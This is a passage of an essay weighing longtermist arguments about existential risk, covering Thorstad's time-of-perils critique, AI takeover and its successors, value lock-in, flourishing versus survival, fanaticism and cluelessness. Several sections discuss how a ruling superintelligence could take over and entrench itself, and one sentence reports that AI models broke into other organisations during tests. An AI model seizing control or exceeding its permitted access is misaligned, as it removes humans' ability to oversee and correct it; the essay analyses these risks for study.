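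On population, Thorstad objects that longtermists often ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support, when they should ask how many are likely to live there. Worldwide, births per woman have fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66 everywhere and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no existential risk. But the projection extends two thousand years from only decades of evidence for low fertility, so it is more a reason not to assume the planet will be full than a forecast.

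Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humans begin settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's figures, spending on survival does more good than spending on health as long as extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. That threshold falls to about 0.15% when Thorstad assumes instead that settlers take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on.

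Permanent danger does not by itself rule out an astronomical future, because the expected number of lives also depends on the size of the population. If 10^19 people per century lived across the Solar System, Thorstad's calculation gives 4 × 10^19 expected lives even at 20% risk per century. That assumes they fill the Solar System immediately, but waiting ten centuries would lower the figure only to about 4 × 10^18. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on a forum, makes a similar point about digital minds, which might create enormous value within a few thousand years. To rule out an astronomical future, Thorstad needs to show that people will neither spread widely nor create such minds before a catastrophe ends their history.

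### Ending the danger without AI

Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis probably false in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. In the later *High risk, low reward*, he concluded more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. He considered three arguments that do not depend on AI: that humanity will become wiser, that it will become richer and spend more on safety, and that it will settle space.

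Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad questions how much this could lower the risk. On unity, at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, and many have at least 5%. A government that cared about everyone would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as one of these, so it should consider existential risk at most twenty times as important. That factor is far smaller than the 2,000-fold drop in risk from 20% to 0.01%. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

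The argument about unity understates what cooperation could do. A united world would not only give more weight to the danger of nuclear war but also remove the rivalry that makes such a war likely. It would likewise remove the rivalry behind a race between countries to build AI. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should expect such unity within a few centuries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with safety spending, and under a range of conditions the best allocation of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the greatest dangers come from new technology,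 not from consumption. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. He also argues that countries will probably spend too little on safety, because each would prefer to let others pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

Settling space would protect people against natural disasters, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent system that controlled the Earth, and he suspects that people capable of killing everyone on Earth with a virus could also send it to Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be much safer because nothing could reach them faster than light and they might have years of warning.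 But settling them is many centuries off, and if the risk is 20% a century, people have only about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

Thorstad makes a good case that none of these would be enough alone, but the effects of several improvements could multiply. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, a hazard has to get past prevention, response and resilience. If each of these defences failed a tenth as often, the risk would fall a thousandfold, from 20% to 0.02%. This is at least imaginable for engineered pandemics, with controls on dangerous research, quick detection of new pathogens, and well-stocked refuges.

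Lasting safety is harder to imagine when the threat is a hostile AI system that can plan around people's defences. AI accounts for well over half of the one-in-six total existential risk that Ord estimates. Anyone who shares his estimates and expects lasting safety must therefore believe that AI will stop being a serious danger, whatever they think will happen with pandemics and nuclear weapons.

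### AI as a remedy for other risks

Many longtermists go further and expect advanced AI to end the other dangers. Bostrom has suggested that a single entity able to manage existential risks could come to control civilisation. An AI system in that position might detect a dangerous virus early, design a vaccine within days, enforce treaties that countries would otherwise break, and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

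Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, divides the case into 18 premises about present risk, AI's ability to reduce it, the value of the future, and morality. He doesn't give his own probability for each premise, but he calculates the probability of the whole case if all 18 are necessary, independent and equally probable. It is 0.00038% if each premise has a probability of 50%, and 0.56% if each has a probability of 75%. He warns that the premises are correlated and that some may be unnecessary, so these numbers are only illustrations.

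They are also too low for the narrower question of whether survival would lead to lasting safety. Several of Bernard's premises concern how dangerous AI is now, and others concern whether animals and digital minds will have good lives. If AI turned out to be easy to align, one of his premises would be false, but lasting safety would become more likely. Only five of the 18 bear directly on lasting safety:

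- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop any misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with harmful aims ever controls it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

With the same assumptions as before, the probability that all five hold is about 3% at 50% each and 24% at 75% each.

There are good reasons to doubt each of them. In biology, attack may remain easier than defence, so even a very capable system could protect people only through constant surveillance, which they might refuse. Bernard thinks war between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and AI could make it more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to make a system less capable to keep it aligned, which might leave it too weak for the job. In a comment below the report, Bernard writes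 that he is least confident about AI's ability to reduce other risks drastically and to stay aligned almost indefinitely.

A system that could stop every dangerous group on Earth would also be powerful enough to rule the world. Giving AI more power to protect people therefore increases the harm that would result if it were misaligned or if whoever controls it used it to take over. If people keep the power to overrule it, they limit this danger but may also weaken the protection.

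### How much confidence is enough

The strongest reply to Thorstad is that preventing a catastrophe can have astronomical value even if lasting safety is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad* supposes a 10% chance that people could ever reduce existential risk to nearly zero, and a 10% chance that, if so, no other catastrophe would kill them before they managed it. Preventing a catastrophe would then have a hundredth of the value it would have if it guaranteed lasting safety, which is still an astronomical amount.

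The same reasoning applies to the project that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth. It was worth 200 centuries if the risk then falls to 0.01%, and 0.1 centuries if the risk never falls. Someone who gives the safe future a 10% chance should value the project at about 20 centuries. Even a 1% chance makes it worth about 2.1 centuries, 21 times its value if the risk never falls. Some longtermists think a safe future is much more likely than this. Rethink Priorities quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state with close to zero risk.

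Expecting a 20% risk per century after this one also does not imply that the future will be short. Suppose there is an even chance that the later risk will be 40% per century for ever or 0.01% per century for ever. The average risk is 20%, but if humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 5,000 more, almost all of them contributed by the low-risk possibility. Thorstad's simple model gives only five because it treats the 20% as known and permanent. Nobody knows what the risk will be in the year 3000, so this assumption is a serious weakness when the model is used to estimate the value of the future.

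How much a modest probability of lower future risk helps a project's case depends on how cost-effective the project already was. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, if risk were certain to drop to 0.01% after this century, the cost per life-year would fall back to about $28 to $79. If the drop has only a 10% chance, the cost is about $280 to $790, which is far less than $35,000 to $100,000 but still more than Thorstad's $100 for global health. A programme that achieved the same reduction for a tenth of the price would cost less per life-year than global health.

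*Contra Thorstad* avoids this problem by assuming far more future lives, up to 10^52 or even infinitely many. Its conclusion then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, and many people distrust that kind of reasoning. If the future is confined to the Earth, it matters a great deal whether the chance of lasting safety is 10% or 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell which.

### What this means for AI and other risks

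If Thorstad is right about the arguments that don't involve AI, the longtermist case for reducing any existential risk rests on a premise about AI. A donor who funds vaccines for the sake of the vast future would be relying on AI to keep people safe after the pandemic. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* remarks that this argument is quite different from a warning against dangerous technology. It requires people to build a dangerous technology, control it, and use it to eliminate every other danger. People who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept the argument.

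They could still accept a weaker case. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, survivors could expect about 100 more centuries, or a trillion lives at ten billion per century. Preventing extinction would then save over a hundred times as many lives as there are people now. The future would be worth protecting, but at Millett and Snyder-Beattie's price, pandemic prevention would cost $1,800 to $5,000 per life-year, well above the cost per life-year in global health.

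Work on AI depends less on the hypothesis if one accepts Greaves and MacAskill's inputs. With those inputs, it needs only 25 billion future lives to match bednets, and humanity can expect about 50 billion if it survives now, even at a permanent 20% risk.

If AI is what would end the time of perils, other risks would still matter, because people have to be alive to build the protective system. But AI work has an advantage if it makes lasting protection more likely. Suppose people will survive AI either way, but good design would lower the later extinction risk from 1% to 0.01% a century. That would extend the expected future from 100 centuries to 10,000, which is worth almost as much as preventing extinction in a world that was already going to be safe.

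The hypothesis also implies that delay adds risk. Ord's estimates imply a risk of roughly 7% a century from sources other than AI. If a protective system would end those risks, postponing it by ten years would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year pause would improve the odds only if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than that. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% could easily think a pause would achieve this, while someone who puts it at 0.5% could not.

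## What would be lost: extinction, AI takeover and lasting bad outcomes

Multiplying a cut in risk by the value of the whole human future makes sense if a catastrophe would leave nothing behind, which is roughly true of an asteroid or a virus. After an AI takeover, however, the AI systems would still exist and might settle space. Because resources are useful for almost any goal, Greaves and MacAskill expect a ruling system to have reason to spread to other stars and keep an enormous workforce, which might consist almost entirely of AI. Nobody knows whether those workers would be conscious or how well they would live, and the long-run case for preventing a takeover depends heavily on both.

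### Replacements for humanity

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace us. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. These guesses imply about a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements would do as well as humans on average, preventing a pandemic from killing everyone is worth only a quarter as much as it first appears.

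An AI takeover could prevent other intelligent life from replacing humanity, because the AI systems would already occupy the Earth and might reach the stars before aliens did. If the systems were not conscious, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point could be worth up to four times as much as reducing the risk of extinction from a virus by the same amount. The factor would be smaller if aliens could still settle part of the same region of space. Here the value of the future favours reducing AI risk over pandemic risk, by about as much as the threefold difference between Ord's probabilities for the two risks. But the factor depends on how often intelligent life evolves and builds a civilisation, which is hard to estimate because humans are the only known example.

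### Unconscious, flourishing and suffering successors

Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. If we ignore other species and aliens, the long-run loss from an AI takeover is 1 minus the value of the AI successors' future.

| Successors | Value of their future | Loss from the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | 0 | 1 |
| Conscious, with lives as good as people would have had | 1 | 0 |
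| Conscious, with lives as bad as people's would have been good | −1 | 2 |

If the successors are unconscious, the argument from future lives gives the same result as for extinction, because nobody would exist to benefit, even if the machines covered the galaxy with laboratories.

If the successors flourish, the same argument gives no long-run reason to prevent the takeover. The takeover could still be terrible for the eight billion people alive at the time, but their deaths would count for little in a total that includes trillions of later lives. On the population figures Greaves and MacAskill use, a Milky Way full of digital minds would contain a billion times as many lives as one full of biological humans. A strict total utilitarian who expected that humans would never create digital minds should welcome a takeover by happy ones.

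Many people will see this as a reason to doubt total utilitarianism. They may think that it matters who inherits the future, or that successors who seized it have no right to it, but neither claim follows from a count of lives. Greaves and MacAskill avoid the problem in their calculation by counting only AI catastrophes at least as bad as human extinction. Their definition of "human" also includes any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones, so replacement by AI would not always be a loss on their terms.

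Successors who suffer would make a takeover worse than extinction. Researchers call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks". In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions draft work in which he estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. That weighting raises the loss in the bottom row from 2 to between 5 and 11. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things, and he notes that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce them.

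Someone who is unsure which successors to expect can average over the possibilities, counting a flourishing future as 1, an unconscious one as 0 and a suffering one as -1. If there is a 60% chance that the successors are unconscious, a 30% chance that they flourish and a 10% chance that they suffer, their future has an expected value of 0.2, and the loss from a takeover is 0.8. If suffering counts five times as much, the loss is 1.2. Both figures are fairly close to the loss of 1 from extinction, so uncertainty about successors changes the ranking of risks much less than the disputes about probability do. The nature of the successors could matter far more to someone who is nearly sure that they would flourish, or who expects them to vastly outnumber the people who would otherwise have lived.

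### A choice between populated futures

Greaves and MacAskill's idea of persistent states, conditions that last extremely long once they begin, also explains how present actions could affect such futures. An action can have lasting effects if two of these states differ in value, the world may soon settle into one of them, and the action changes how likely each one is.

A world under a ruling superintelligence could be as persistent as extinction. The ruler could monitor every part of society, and it would never have to die because it could copy itself as easily as people copy software. Systems with different goals would produce different persistent states, some much better than others, but most with large populations. Even a dictator who handed power to an AI system might want a very large number of human followers. Greaves and MacAskill therefore treat work on AI mainly as a way to improve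 future lives, whereas work on asteroids and pandemics affects whether there will be any.

This makes the case for AI work less dependent on the view that creating happy people is good. Suppose ten billion beings will live in the year 3000 whatever happens, each with a welfare of 8 if AI development goes well and 3 if it goes badly. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still prefer the future in which everyone has 8.

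The two futures would probably contain different individuals, which makes them incomparable on a "narrow" person-affecting view. Greaves and MacAskill find that implausible and prefer "wide" views, which typically match each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compare how well they fare. In the example, the two people in each pair differ by 5. AI work can also appeal to people who expect the future to contain more bad than good. They have no reason to preserve humanity for the sake of later generations, but they can still try to improve a future that will exist anyway.

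All this requires successors who can fare well or badly. If the ruling system and its workers are unconscious, nobody lives in the future after the takeover, and the loss again depends on whether it is good to create happy people. A pessimist about human life might even prefer that outcome. For someone with a person-affecting view, the strength of the special long-run case for reducing AI risk therefore depends on how likely the successors are to be conscious.

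### Lock-in under human control

A lasting bad outcome could come about even if AI obeys people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how people could use advanced AI to make their values permanent. They say lock-in happens at a particular time if the long-run future of some feature of the world is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. The feature can go on changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world through superintelligence, its government might change greatly over the centuries, but the contest between the two countries could still have determined which values were likely to prevail.

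Forethought's summary says that a dominant power could preserve a constitution by building an AGI to enforce it, giving that AGI control over the military and police, and storing copies of it in many places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could start up the original to check whether those versions had drifted from its goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do.

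Past regimes ended because leaders died, their successors had different values, people rebelled, or rivals and inventions upset the balance of power. AI could weaken each of these causes. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later ruler might not need surveillance, because designers could create citizens who sincerely approved of the regime. Rivals would matter less under a world government, or if star systems were so easy to defend that whoever claimed them first could keep them forever.

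A regime would not need all of these technologies at the beginning. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take roughly 10,000 years, and about a 6% chance of completing the 27 stages needed to last a billion years. These chances are low, but not negligible when the stakes are this large. The estimates depend on the chance of success staying at 90% as the stages grow longer, and no government has provided evidence that it would.

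History gives good reason to doubt lock-in, since almost nothing political has lasted even a thousand years. MacAskill replies that the world may yet settle, as a roulette ball does. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with future stability, but it doesn't show that stability is coming. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could shape life for billions of years, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a more detailed argument, but it concerns what technology would make possible, and people would still have to choose to use it that way.

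MacAskill thinks some people would try to keep their power, because people with power usually do. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and that most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. He does not derive the figure from a model.

### Survival and flourishing

If people can influence the quality of a lasting future, preventing catastrophe may not be the most valuable thing they can do. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways of improving the future. "Surviving" means avoiding a future with almost no value, and "flourishing" means improving the future that people get if they survive. Write S for the probability of surviving this century and F for the expected value of the future after that, as a share of the best feasible future. Then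 the expected value of the future is roughly

S × F

MacAskill's main illustration sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future ideal without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The arithmetic is right, and so are the ratios for the other estimates that MacAskill and Forethought give:

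| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from an ideal future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The comparison overstates the case for working on flourishing, because nobody knows how to produce an ideal future. A smaller improvement is easier to imagine, and MacAskill calculates that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the 20% risk.

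The ratio is above 1 whenever F is lower than S, so the argument depends on F being low. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its worst flaws might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a society would already be 90% as good as the best feasible future should put survival first. If S is 80%, making survival certain would then add 18 points, while making the future ideal would add 8. Rough forecasts exist for S, but estimates of F rest mostly on moral philosophy.

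Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world in which someone has to prevent a catastrophe is probably a badly run one. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future they save is then 1.9% rather than 10%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much. For AI, higher risk could also go with a better future. If a given amount of computing power can support much more capable AI than people expect, takeover is more likely, but the same computing power could also create more value. Forethought thinks the first correlation, between higher risk and a worse future, is stronger, but accepts that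 this is debatable.

The result also depends on where the boundary between surviving and flourishing lies. Forethought counts a future as survival if it is worth at least about 0.1% of the best feasible one. An AI takeover that led to a future worth 1% would therefore count as survival, and preventing it would count as work on flourishing. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* makes the related objection that most forms of lock-in that matter would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. If so, a donor who cares only about existential risk already has a reason to oppose permanent dictatorship, and much of the dispute is about labels. In its summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought still makes the practical point that people can influence what becomes locked in, and when. A fund that counts only extinctions and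 takeovers would miss those opportunities.

### Whether present work can steer the outcome

MacAskill thinks the best objection to his view is about tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort would achieve. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement, but rules about AI rights or resources in space usually need governments to act, perhaps many of them. Some of these problems may also arise only after AI has transformed the world. By then, today's proposals could be irrelevant and AI systems could do most of the research.

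Forethought estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that the problem it addresses is about 100 times larger. Multiplying these guesses would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is sensible given how little evidence supports the numbers. It also has a precedent for optimism, because work on AI takeover once seemed hopelessly speculative, with hardly anywhere to work or donate, and dozens of organisations now do it.

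Some proposals concern decisions that governments and companies already face. Developers choose which values to train into current models, and what they learn could help them choose values for a superintelligence. Choosing well might improve the future even if the superintelligence later escaped control. Governments will soon have to decide who owns minerals in asteroids, which could set a precedent for larger claims. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the first country or company to seize the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority, because it might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Early rules could help prevent this, but a country with that much power might ignore them.

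Present judgements about what makes a future good may also be wrong. MacAskill says we should assume we have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures look like, and committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. This is safer than planning utopia, but it isn't neutral, because someone would have to protect the arrangement from those who want to end it. A protector strong enough to do that could entrench its own values.

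Doubts of this kind also affect work on AI takeover. If nobody can judge which of two populated futures would be better, nobody can say that a world under AI would be worse than one under humans, and the long-run case for preventing a takeover fails along with the case for improving human futures. One could reply that AI values may differ from ours far more than human values differ from each other, which makes the judgement easier. That seems reasonable if the AI successors are unconscious or suffering, but it is much harder to be confident if they live well in ways we don't understand.

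### Whether preventing takeover comes first

*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* argues that a project's value depends on how it changes both the odds of survival and the future after survival. This is a reply to the view that we should secure survival first and leave the quality of the future to later generations, who will know more. The paper concedes, though, that people who simply maximise survival won't go badly wrong. MacAskill's model multiplies any gain in the value of the future given survival (F) by the probability of survival (S), so a 20% risk of catastrophe removes only a fifth of the value of work on flourishing. In *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival*, he puts this risk at a little below 20%, counting all futures with almost no value, not just extinction.

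For someone much more pessimistic, preventing takeover comes first. If S is 5% and F is 10%, guaranteeing survival would gain 9.5 points, while guaranteeing an ideal future if we survive would gain only 4.5. Most work on flourishing would then be wasted, though efforts to give AI better values could still help if it took over.

Waiting is also reasonable for problems that will still be open later. Nobody needs to decide this decade how to divide distant galaxies. Philanthropists could save money now to buy AI labour when it is much more capable, a possibility that MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). But a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter accepts the case for waiting only if somebody will take up the neglected work later.

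It is risky to put off dealing with concentrated power. To seize a country with AI, a small group would need systems that reliably do what it wants, so this danger could peak just as developers solve alignment. A company or government that had seized power by then would have little reason to reconsider who should hold it.

### Which work each view favours

Preventing AI takeover is the natural priority for anyone who values future happy lives and expects AI successors to be unconscious. On that view, it saves as much of the future as preventing extinction, and possibly more if AI would also displace other species and aliens. It should generally also be the priority for people who think takeover is very likely, whatever they believe about flourishing, and for people with a person-affecting view who expect AI successors to suffer.

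The case for preventing concentrated power is strongest for people who expect humans to keep control of AI but distrust whoever ends up controlling it. MacAskill thinks future dictators are more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic, and could torture enemies for entertainment. This makes the work attractive to people who give extra weight to suffering. The work may conflict with preventing AI takeover, because putting all advanced AI under one authority would make it easier to stop reckless developers but also easier for that authority to rule everyone.

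The treatment of digital minds matters most to those who think AI could be conscious and that most future minds will be digital. Even if humans stay in control, those minds could suffer on a vast scale if people found their labour useful and denied that they had interests. The case for protecting them doesn't depend on the view that creating happy people is good. However, giving AI systems property and political rights before anyone understands their aims could help them gain power. If they turned out not to be conscious, those rights would also direct resources to systems that cannot benefit from them. A person who takes digital minds seriously therefore has reason to fund research on consciousness and support temporary protections now, but to wait until people know more before granting permanent rights.

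## Tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply that a $100 gift to AI safety work has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe. The gift looks valuable only because so many future lives depend on averting one. Some people who accept expected value in ordinary decisions reject it when the probabilities are this small. Others doubt that anyone can tell whether the gift would do good or harm. Assuming that the future will be larger doesn't answer either objection. It makes success more valuable without making it more likely, and it increases the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

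### Fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a large good that is certain or nearly so. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any amount of good v, there is some amount V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because ε × V is greater than v whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε.

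Greaves and MacAskill give an example with the same odds as the $100 gift. One option saves a thousand people for certain, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The second saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but choosing it almost certainly means that a thousand people die and no one is saved.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Another is to limit how much any outcome can count. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series of gambles to show a problem with both. Suppose someone can save a million people for certain, and is then offered a series of trades. Each trade lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current level and makes the prize ten times bigger. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,750 of them the chance is below one in a trillion. A person who prefers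 the original million to the final gamble must think that at least one of the trades was not an improvement.

Wilkinson adds that rejecting fanaticism can make today's choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If value has an upper limit, for example, extra happy lives may count for less when there have already been many, so a donor would need to know how well the Egyptians lived. He also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a long shot must be worthless, but it doesn't show that maximizing expected value is right in such cases.

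Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position called permissivism, according to the summary *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Permissivism allows a person's preferences to be incomplete, so that neither the gamble nor the safe option has to rank higher. A donor could then reasonably choose either, with no duty to fund long shots.

### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of averting one

The probability that an AI catastrophe happens is different from the probability that a particular donor prevents it. People often defend AI work against the charge of fanaticism by citing the first, which is not tiny. Ord puts it at 10%, and so did the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Suppose the risk is 10% rather than the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it. A $100 gift then has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Even if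 disaster were otherwise certain, the chance would be only one in a billion.

The same distinction applies to the other risks. The figures below follow from Greaves and MacAskill's inputs.

| Work | Chance that the whole project averts extinction or something as bad | Chance that $100 does |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy ($1 billion) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| Pandemic prevention ($250 billion) | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.5 quadrillion |
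| Further asteroid detection ($1.2 billion) | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 3.6 quintillion |

The objection is therefore weaker for AI than for asteroids. A government that ignored every chance below one in a million would fund the AI project and neither of the others. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a person runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying by cycling 35 miles or driving 500, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. But the evidence about asteroids is far better, so a donor who moves from asteroids to AI gets a higher estimated chance of success with much less reason to trust the estimate.

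All three projects can secure an astronomical future only if humanity also stays safe for a very long time afterwards. Rethink Priorities says that anyone whose case rests only on AI bringing about this lasting safety must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. If the probability is 1%, the chance that $100 for AI work secures an astronomical future falls to one in a hundred trillion.

### Acting together

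Greaves and MacAskill think the objection to acting on tiny probabilities is weaker for a society than for an individual. If a society spends $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, a donor who gives $10,000 of it adds only a one-in-ten-billion chance. (The total in the paper is $10 billion, which would make the donor's chance one in a hundred billion.) They found hardly any everyday decisions that rest on such odds. The closest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they suspect people do this for other reasons.

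Donors can reply that they are acting together. If ten million people could each give $100 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each ignored that chance because it was so small, they would together give up a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing it. It would be odd if each of them should keep the money, but their government should tax them $100 each for the same purpose. Many people reason this way about voting, since a single vote almost never decides an election.

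But the individual's $100 will still almost certainly make no difference to the outcome, since the other 9,999,999 people will give or not give whatever she does. For the collective argument to persuade her, she has to think that she should do her part in a worthwhile joint effort even when her part makes no difference. That is a respectable moral view, but it is different from the expected value reasoning that originally supported the gift. A government or a large foundation doesn't need this view because it controls the whole sum, though on these inputs its $1 billion would still avert nothing 99,999 times out of 100,000.

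### Simple and complex cluelessness

All of this assumes the donor knows whether her gift raises or lowers the risk. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about the overall consequences of what we do. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly changes when many other people reach their destinations. This affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children will affect the world for thousands of years. These effects don't fade, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly.

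Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, calls this the simple form of the problem and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories should get the same probability, so they cancel in expected value even though the actual effects won't. Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle can contradict itself. For a book whose colour you know nothing about, the probability of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves replies that the principle should be restricted rather than abandoned, since doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial. *The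 Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

In the complex form, there are real reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be good and real reasons to expect them to be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is malaria bednets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population being better. The effects on everyone else could be greater than the benefit to the children. So people who worry about the long-run effects of AI work can't avoid this problem by giving to global health instead, unless they count only the effects they can foresee.

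### AI safety work that backfires

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. They are right that this isn't a case of simple cluelessness, since people do the work to make AI safer, which is some reason to expect that it will. But there are also specific reasons to expect harm. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which attracts customers and investment and may speed up development. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

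Concern about safety also helped to build the leading laboratories. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies now compete to build the most capable systems, and in 2026 both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. Their supporters can argue that less careful developers would otherwise be in the lead, and that safety researchers need access to the best models. We cannot test these claims by rerunning the past decade without these companies.

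Whether a programme reduces risk on average depends on how likely it is to backfire. Suppose a $1 billion programme is certain to change the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, but might change it in either direction. If the chance of backfiring is 30%, the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 250,000 on average. At 50%, the expected change is zero. At 60%, the programme raises the risk by 1 in 500,000 on average, which is an expected loss of two quintillion lives if 10^24 future lives are at stake.

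The direction of the effect is much clearer for asteroid detection. A telescope survey doesn't put more asteroids on course for the Earth, and the risk of misuse comes mainly from the technology for deflecting asteroids, not for finding them. Pandemic work is mixed, because stockpiles of masks are very unlikely to cause a pandemic, but experiments that make a virus more contagious in order to study it might.

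Work on AI risk also varies in its side effects. Research that makes models more reliable gives developers a better product, while rules that require outside inspection help developers less and may slow them down. Slowing them down could do harm if it let a more reckless developer catch up, so it is not certain that even these rules would reduce risk.

### Imprecise probabilities and unawareness

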